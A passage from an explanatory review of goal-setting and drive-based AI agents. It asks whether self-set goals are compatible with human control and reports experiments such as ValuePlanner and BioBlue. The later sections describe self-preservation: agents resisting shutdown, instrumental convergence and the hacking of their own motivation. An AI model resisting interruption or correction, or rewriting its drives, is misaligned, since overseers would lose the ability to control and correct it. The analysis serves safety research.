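3. A conventional planner called Fast Downward searches for actions that achieve the first goal. If it finds none, the language model has to diagnose the problem and revise the list.
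4. After each success, the model reviews the remaining goals and may combine them, for example by fetching milk while the agent is already at the fridge.

The designers treat a failed search as proof that the goal is impossible. But they gave the planner only 15 seconds, so some searches may have failed because time ran out.

The experiment placed the agent in a simulated home with 94 objects, using five sets of value weights and two starting conditions. An exhausted agent that valued achievement slept before working, while a rested one with the same weights did not need to sleep first. From the same starting condition, an agent that valued hedonism chose leisure and one that valued stewardship cleaned.

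The comparison included four other methods. ReAct reasons one step at a time, Reflexion revises its approach after written feedback, Plan-and-Solve makes a complete plan at the start, and D2A generates activities from a set of desires. All four received the same descriptions of the seven values. A language model scored the value gained and estimated each agent's priorities from its actions. The third column shows how well these estimates matched the real order, where 1 is a perfect match.

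| Method | Value gained | Match with the agent's priorities | Types of action used |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 7.6 | 0.81 | 7.3 |
| Reflexion | 11.5 | 0.76 | 10.5 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 11.8 | 0.79 | 10.6 |
| D2A | 11.9 | 0.75 | 10.1 |
| ValuePlanner | 17.1 | 0.80 | 16.1 |

ValuePlanner gained the most value, but its behaviour matched its priorities no better than ReAct's, so its advantage was in planning. Without the rounds of criticism, it scored 12.4, hardly more than D2A. Turning off the review after each success raised the score to 18.3, although more actions failed. Scores varied widely between runs, so the increase may be due to chance.

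The test also favoured ValuePlanner because its critic looked for improvements in the same quantity that the evaluator scored. Two small studies with people offer some support for the evaluator. In one, 13 people compared pairs of action sequences, and their preferences largely agreed with the evaluator's scores. In the other, people who watched an agent's behaviour guessed its priorities better than chance.

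### Whose goals are they?

ValuePlanner chooses to clean the kitchen based on the weight its designers gave to stewardship. Supporters of the *enactive* approach to the mind would say that this standard is therefore not the agent's own. On their view, a living creature perceives and thinks as part of keeping itself alive in its surroundings. Food matters to an animal because the animal would die without it.

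Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, apply this idea to machines by distinguishing the ability to judge whether one's own behaviour is succeeding from having standards of success that come from oneself. They argue that language models have neither, because these models learn by imitating human text and depend on outside signals to evaluate what they produce. A reinforcement learning agent can judge its own behaviour, since it learns from the consequences of its actions, but its standards come from the designer who wrote its reward function. Rafiee and Sutton think intrinsic motivation makes an agent's standards less rigid without making them fully its own.

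Eko's juggling record is a counterexample to part of this, because Eko judged its behaviour by a standard it had set. The island supplied the timings, but nobody told Eko that they invalidated the record, and Eko came up with the stricter rules itself. Rafiee and Sutton could answer that its ideas of what juggling is and why cheating spoils a record came from human writing.

One reply is that people did not choose their standards either. Evolution made sugar pleasant, injury painful and perhaps, as Barto suggested, exploration rewarding. If goals based on standards that came from outside are not an agent's own, then people have no goals of their own, which is hard to believe.

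The reply answers an objection about where an agent's standards come from, but the enactive objection is also about what those standards do for the agent. Evolution gave an animal its hunger, but the animal dies if it ignores that hunger, whereas nothing happens to Eko if it never touches the ring. The agents in TerraLingua die if they don't eat, but only because a program stops running them, under a rule their designers could delete. A robot that has to keep its own battery charged is more like the animal. Rafiee and Sutton leave open whether self-maintenance in a machine would mean maintaining its battery charge, its hardware or the skills it has learned.

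Self-maintenance is too strict as a general test of whether a goal is an agent's own. A hunger striker's goal works against survival, yet few people would deny that it is the striker's own. It seems more reasonable to ask whether a goal fits with the agent's other choices and lasts when circumstances change. An agent could pass that test even if a designer or a body of text supplied its standards. Experiments can partly settle whether language-model agents pass it.

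### Role-play or a stable motivation?

If a household robot goes up to explore the attic, its model may have a lasting tendency to explore, or it may be continuing a story from its prompt about a curious robot. The behavior would look the same either way, so the owner would have to change something, such as the prompt, to tell which explanation is right.

Adding a coded personality module does not necessarily change an agent's behavior visibly. Lan (2026), in *Towards Human-Like Interaction*, compared a module that stores and updates personality traits with an ordinary prompt describing a personality. The agent chose the same basic action with either method in 62 of 64 matched decisions. Within the module, different traits changed how the program scored the options but often not which option it chose, so most of these differences would not be apparent from the final choices alone.

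Eko kept its range of activities without SOUL.md, which suggests that the model itself tends toward varied activity. A stronger test would be to prompt the agent with a character that conflicts with this tendency. If an agent told that it loves routine and dislikes surprises still ran experiments, role-play would be a poor explanation. Cloos and colleagues did not try this. They also used only one island, so they could not check whether an agent that drew pictures there would do something similar in another environment, such as a kitchen or a spreadsheet.

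An agent's sacrifices can show how strongly it is following a goal without showing where the goal came from. TerraLingua's creative agents gave up food and offspring to keep writing, but a single paragraph had produced that behaviour.

Curiosity allows a more specific prediction, because it should depend on what the agent still has to learn. One Eko agent spent its early hours testing how objects moved, then spent the second half of its run arranging the same cubes into a new pattern every hour. That looks more like a habit or a taste for variety than a search for knowledge about the island. Researchers could test this by changing a physical rule halfway through a run, such as making the cubes slippery. A curious agent should notice the change, investigate until it understood it, and then lose interest. An agent playing the role of an island artist might treat the change only as an obstacle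 to building its towers.

The agent that drew 25 figures chose each new one by reading a list of the old ones in its notes, so the list may have sustained the project after every reset. Researchers could test this by deleting the list. If the agent went back to drawing, the preference would probably lie in the model. If it took up climbing instead, the list had largely sustained the project. The editing method that revealed where Eko stored its techniques could also show where it stored its projects.

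An agent may also do what it thinks an audience expects. In early runs, before Cloos and colleagues isolated the agents, some worked out from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and began writing notes about what it was testing. Isolation removed those clues, but an empty island and repeated requests to continue might still look like a test. Researchers could hide the same opportunities for play in an ordinary job, such as tidying a virtual warehouse, and see what the agent does when it finishes early.

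None of these tests measures the model's internal activity. With ValuePlanner, an engineer can make the agent start cleaning by raising the weight on stewardship. The closest equivalent in a trained model would be a pattern of internal activity that predicts which goal the agent will choose under many different prompts. Cloos and colleagues did not look for such a pattern. If researchers found one, and strengthening or weakening it changed the agent's goals accordingly, the pattern would work like a drive.

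## Are self-set goals compatible with human control?

People control a robot if they can interrupt it, correct its goals and switch it off. A robot that sets its own goals might set one that conflicts with this, such as reaching its charger when its owner wants it to stop. The argument for concern has four premises:

1. The agent's goals follow from its drives.
2. Its designers tuned those drives to keep the agent working.
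3. A safety drive makes the agent value its own continued operation.
4. The agent can foresee that people might interrupt it, and can do something about it.

If all four are true, the agent may resist interruption. But each is true of some designs and false of others.

CLARION fits the first premise, because its program computes the strength of every goal from its drives. A robot that also treats orders as candidate goals fits it only partly. Suppose an order to switch off always has a strength of 0.6. The robot obeys if its energy drive is 0.5, but keeps heading for its charger if the drive is 0.7. The designer can prevent this by handling the order outside goal selection, for example with a switch that cuts power to the motors regardless of the drives.

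*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) supports the second premise. It describes internal variables such as energy, heat and motor strain as measures of the agent's "operational integrity" rather than its performance at outside tasks. But designers can choose drives for other purposes. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues' robot gets drives from its user's requests, and ValuePlanner assigns a weight to caring for the home.

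The third premise depends on what the safety drive measures. Butz and Reif's maze robot measures its distance from the walls, and switching the robot off in a corner wouldn't change that distance. MADbot's Safety motivation may even turn the rover's power off. A drive to avoid damage is closer to a drive to keep running, but switching a robot off properly doesn't damage it.

The reward formula also affects whether an agent has reason to resist being switched off. Keramati and Gutkin reward an agent for reducing its drive. If all its needs are met, it gains nothing by staying on, because each later fall in drive can only make up for an earlier rise. It then has no reason to resist if it treats being off as zero reward. If its drive is 0.5, though, it could lose up to 0.5 in reward when someone switches it off before it can eat. Berto and colleagues' agent instead earned 1 for every step at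 its set point. With a discount factor of 0.9, that agent would lose about 10 in expected reward if switched off, even when it needed nothing.

The fourth premise does not hold for many of the robots described so far. The maze robot's map contains places but no people, and the Mars rover's planner has no actions that affect ground control. Language-model agents are different, because they have learned from text that discusses off switches. The premise becomes more plausible as agents get better at predicting what people will do.

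### Self-preservation without a safety drive

An agent can have a reason to keep running even if nobody gave it a safety drive. *Instrumental convergence* is the hypothesis that capable agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, gaining resources and keeping their final goals unchanged. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it is switched off. Steve Omohundro called these tendencies "basic AI drives", but unlike hunger, they don't require the agent to have a variable that measures them.

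In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes applies the hypothesis to an agent driven by hunger, pain and curiosity. If the agent expects that people might not recharge it, might hurt it or might give it nothing interesting to do, each drive gives it a reason to seek more control over its situation. Byrnes argues that removing these drives would not solve the problem, because curiosity may be essential for learning and even a wish to design a better solar cell could have the same effect.

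Treating an agent well may not be enough to make it cooperate. Hungry and curious people can be good colleagues, but Byrnes argues that people also have motives such as kindness and respect for norms. An agent without these motives might cooperate only while doing so served its other goals.

How to reduce an agent's self-preservation depends on where it comes from. An engineer can find a self-preservation drive in the program and weaken it. If the agent stays in operation only as a means to another goal, there is no separate drive to weaken, but its reason to stay on ends when that goal does. A robot that has to mop the kitchen by six has a reason to avoid being switched off at five, but not at seven, once the floor is clean. If it also had a drive to stay in operation, it would still have a reason to avoid being switched off at seven.

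Russell and collaborators have shown one way to weaken an agent's incentive to resist being switched off. If the agent is uncertain what a person wants and believes that the person knows best, it has a reason to accept shutdown. Preventing agents from setting their own goals would not remove every danger, since agents pursuing assigned tasks have also caused harm, as Anthropic acknowledged in its September 2026 assessment of security incidents involving its models.

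### Can drives make an agent easier to control?

Some researchers think the right drives would make an agent safer. Pihlakas, in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, contrasts an agent that always seeks more with one whose needs can be met. An agent with a target of 100 paperclips would lose reward for making too many or too few, much as Keramati and Gutkin's agent loses reward for overeating. Once it is close to the target and its other needs are met, it can stay idle.

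Pihlakas argues that such an agent would also be easier to interrupt and correct. An agent built to expect its targets to change has less reason to plan far ahead, and an agent that has reached its current targets has no strong incentive to prevent new ones.

Satisfaction doesn't always last, however. A household robot with a full battery can predict that it will need charging tomorrow, so it may have a reason today to protect its access to the charger. A low discount factor would weaken that reason, but the robot would also fail to charge before a long evening of cleaning. Pihlakas acknowledges a related problem with targets that an agent can't reach. If an ageing battery holds only 80 per cent of its original charge and the set point is still 100, the robot will never reach it and would need some way to give up on the target.

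A commenter on Pihlakas's post objects that an agent with modest aims could create another agent without the same restraint. If the first agent has to keep 100 paperclips in a bin, the second could go to extremes to make that slightly more certain. Pihlakas agrees that this is plausible but replies that an agent should have several objectives and take responsibility for the side effects of any agent it creates. Pihlakas regards satiable drives as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

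A designer can also give an agent drives that depend on other people's needs. Yoshida and Man's agent shared food once its partner's hunger counted towards its own drive, and *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) explores the same idea. But a robot cannot directly measure a person's needs. Byrnes considers a substitute: people score video frames for joy, praise, company and pain, and a network learns to predict their scores. That network might give high scores to people who are strapped to beds and thank the robot for their heroin, to films of happy people, or to strange images that nobody thought to include in the training data.

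An agent can have accurate concern for people and still not accept their control. For example, a robot that cares about a toddler might be reluctant to switch off while the toddler is near the stairs. Its owner may know something the robot doesn't, such as that a grandparent is watching. The robot therefore needs a separate reason to defer to its owner, as well as concern for the toddler.

The third advantage of drives is that people can inspect them. If a robot refuses to leave its charger, an engineer can read its energy drive, find that the gauge is faulty and correct the number. A trained language model may have no single number to read. Inspecting a drive shows what the agent is trying to satisfy, but not necessarily how it will do so. A robot with an energy drive of 0.7 could ask for help or push someone out of the way.

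### Do agents learn when to stop?

Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, tested whether agents could keep to targets in a grid world measuring five squares by five inside its walls. In one test, more food was always better. In others, the agent lost points for having too much or too little food or drink. Another test rewarded two agents for letting each other eat from a single source.

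Pihlakas trained three standard learning algorithms, each with three kinds of network, for about a million steps per trial over 100 trials. The language model GPT-4o-mini had only one trial, with 400 steps of practice and 400 of testing. Pihlakas compared all of these with an agent that moved at random and one that followed handwritten rules. The table shows average scores when the layout changed between episodes. Higher scores are better, and the third column shows the best of the nine trained versions.

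| Test | Random | Best trained agent | GPT-4o-mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More food is always better | 0.9 | 19.9 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| Right amount of food | −90.8 | −90.7 | −92.8 | 8.2 |
| Right amounts of food and drink | −181.8 | −182.1 | −185.5 | 16.1 |
| The same, plus unlimited gold | −177.3 | −174.8 | −169.1 | 16.7 |
| Sharing food | −87.5 | −81.8 | 11.4 | 41.5 |

The best trained agents and GPT-4o-mini could find food, since they scored about as well as the handwritten rules when more was better, but they did no better than random movement when there was a right amount. A fixed layout helped only a little, with the best trained agent scoring −72.9 on the food test. The handwritten rules show that the task was possible, so an agent can receive a reward with a built-in limit and still fail to learn the limit.

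Agents may still be able to learn it. Dulberg and colleagues' agents kept four variables near their set points in a different grid, after far less training. The results may differ because of the networks, the rewards or the layouts. The average scores also don't show whether Pihlakas's agents consumed too much or too little.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the grid and gave language models a simpler task. At each step, the model read its current levels and its reward, then chose how much to consume. Random changes moved the levels up or down. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each had ten trials of 100 steps on every test.

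Both models largely succeeded at keeping one level near its target. With two levels, they often began well and then consumed far too much of one resource. In one trial, GPT-4o mini was 287 units above the target for the second resource at step 28. From step 31 it consumed 15 units, then 20, then 25. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units in a single step and was 10,984 units above the target. The first level stayed within about 10 units of its target in the published excerpt.

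In another trial, the same model seemed to recover. Its second level was 48 units too high at step 62, so it mostly stopped consuming that resource, and by step 66 the level had fallen to 31 units above the target. But at step 67 the model began consuming 5 units at a time, and the level finished 131 units above the target.

Another test let the models divide ten units per step between two resources that each became less valuable as they accumulated. The best strategy was to keep the two in balance. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku gradually shifted towards the first resource and took only that resource from step 11 onwards. It ended with 1,076 units of the first and 154 of the second. A hint about the need for balance helped considerably, but GPT-4o mini still made the same kind of mistake in one trial. It started with five units of each and took only the second resource from step 6 onwards.

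Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may fall back on maximising a single quantity. They also suggest that a model may copy the pattern of its own recent actions, which would fit the steady rise from 15 to 20 to 25. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by hiding the earlier actions while leaving the current levels visible. If the runaway consumption stopped, copying would be the more likely cause.

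The published examples show that such failures happen, but Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose examples of failure and give no overall failure rate. The two papers also differ on how often the models neglected one target. *BioBlue* describes neglect as part of the general pattern, while *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, says it happened sometimes. Both models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones, so the results may not apply to newer models.

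The targets in these tests were also instructions in a prompt. A coded module could compare each level with its set point and block further consumption, even if the language model's output calls for it. *Research agenda for training aligned AIs* (Pihlakas, 2025) proposes another option, training models on rewards with limits. Neither set of experiments tested whether a satisfied agent lets people interrupt it, but Pihlakas plans grid tests of this.

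### Three designs

Researchers disagree about how much motivation a capable agent should have. Yann LeCun proposes fixed drives, as Meta AI summarises in *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose an AI without goals of its own. Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, expects generally intelligent agents to resemble animals and thinks people should settle for imperfect control.

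| Design | Where goals come from | How it is meant to stay safe |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's cost module | drives that the designer hard-wires | learning cannot alter the drives |
| Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI | it has none | it explains and predicts but does not act |
| Minai's bounded alignment | a hierarchy of drives, with self-preservation at the root | it learns values from the start, in stages |

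LeCun's agent has an *intrinsic cost* module that measures its present discomfort, including damage and wasted energy. A second module, the *critic*, learns to predict future discomfort, and the agent chooses actions that should keep total discomfort low over the long run. The cost module can also include social drives, such as finding people's pain unpleasant. LeCun wants the cost module to be immutable so that the agent's behaviour can't drift.

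Keeping the drives fixed preserves whatever the designer wrote, including any mistakes. The critic can also misjudge new plans, since it evaluates them from past experience. Byrnes points out that an agent searching through many unusual plans will tend to find those whose downsides the critic underestimates. For example, if a household robot has never encountered a flood, its critic might highly rate a plan to wash the floor with a garden hose.

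Bengio and colleagues propose a Scientist AI with two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. To keep the system from acquiring goals, they propose a training objective that doesn't depend on the system's effects in the real world. They would also ask it for predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence, so that it can't make a prediction come true by announcing it.

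The Scientist AI could check the actions of an agent that does have goals. Suppose a household robot proposes carrying a pan of hot oil past a toddler, and the owner accepts at most a 0.1 per cent chance of injury. If the Scientist AI estimates the chance at 2 per cent, it blocks the action. The robot can keep its hunger and curiosity, since neither drive affects the limit. The protection depends on how accurate the estimate is, and somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues present the Scientist AI as a research plan, so they argue for the design but report no tests of a finished system.

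Minai doubts that an agent can be both fully obedient and generally capable. A robot waiter or nursing assistant would have to handle unexpected situations, which in Minai's view requires autonomy, creativity, goals of its own and lifelong learning. The same abilities would let it deceive or disobey. Minai therefore aims for behaviour that is "almost always acceptable" to almost everyone it affects, which is roughly what people expect of well-behaved humans and trained animals.

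To achieve this, Minai would build agents that people can understand, give them inborn traits that make them easier to train, and teach them values from the beginning. Minai compares this with teaching a child to avoid tantrums before the child is capable of worse. Developers now usually train a capable model first and correct its behaviour afterwards, which Minai thinks leaves underlying harmful tendencies in place.

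No one can judge whether "almost always" is safe enough without a number. A robot that makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets 99.9 per cent of them right still gets one wrong every day. That might be tolerable if it puts a cup in the wrong cupboard, but not if it drops a pan of oil.

Minai's comparison with animals is also weaker than it looks. Evolution gave animals a drive for self-preservation because those without one left fewer descendants, but a designer can build a robot that charges itself without making it value its own survival. Minai considers off switches futile because future agents may be numerous, independent and beyond human supervision. This may be true of software spread across many computers, but it is much less convincing for a household robot. The difficulty of supervising such agents could also be a reason not to build them.

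### How learning can change an agent's goals

An agent that starts out safe may not stay safe as it learns. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, by Herd, Read and colleagues, describes four ways an agent's effective goals can change.

| Change | What happens | Example in a household robot |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation drift | the agent comes to value new things | it values praise, which used to follow cleaning, for its own sake |
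| Representation drift | it interprets the same goal differently | it learns about bacteria and no longer counts a mopped floor as clean |
| Motivation hacking | it alters its own motivation system | it sets its tidiness drive permanently to zero |
| Representation hacking | it changes its picture of the world so that its goals seem fulfilled | it spends its time in a simulation of a clean house |

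Motivation drift resembles how CLARION acquires derived drives. Herd and colleagues think such changes make people flexible but would make an artificial agent unpredictable. The obvious remedy is to hard-wire the goals, as LeCun proposes for the cost module.

Hard-wiring makes representation drift more dangerous. If the robot's only goal is a clean floor, its behavior depends entirely on what it takes "clean" to mean, which can change as it learns. A robot that also values the owner's comfort, a quiet house and its usual routine has other reasons not to scrub the floor with bleach all night. Herd and colleagues give the example of a Christian who loses their faith but still believes in helping the poor. They first valued helping the poor as a way to follow God's word, but came to value it for its own sake.

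Like the other remedies, letting value spread in this way makes another problem worse. It brings back motivation drift and makes representation hacking harder to prevent. For example, an agent that values rabbits may come to value anything resembling them, including simulated rabbits that are easier to look after.

Whether an agent would hack its own motivation depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose the robot could set its tidiness drive to zero. If it predicts the state of the house and judges that state by its present goals, it foresees a dirty floor and leaves the drive alone. If it instead chooses the action with the highest estimated future reward, and the change would bring a large reward, it makes the change. Predicting the whole outcome takes much more computation, so Herd and colleagues suggest that the agent could use quick estimates of reward to decide what to think about,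 but would have to predict the consequences in full before it acted.

This remedy could also make an agent harder to correct. Suppose a robot values a spotless floor, but its owner decides that a weekly clean is enough. If the robot judges the new setting by its present goal, it foresees a dirtier floor and has a reason to object. LeCun's cost module would be similarly hard to correct, since he wants to protect it from outside changes as well as from learning. The owner needs a robot that can't rewrite its own drives but accepts changes to them from an authorised person. Pihlakas has proposed general principles for building an agent that accepts new targets, but says the details still need to be worked out and tested.
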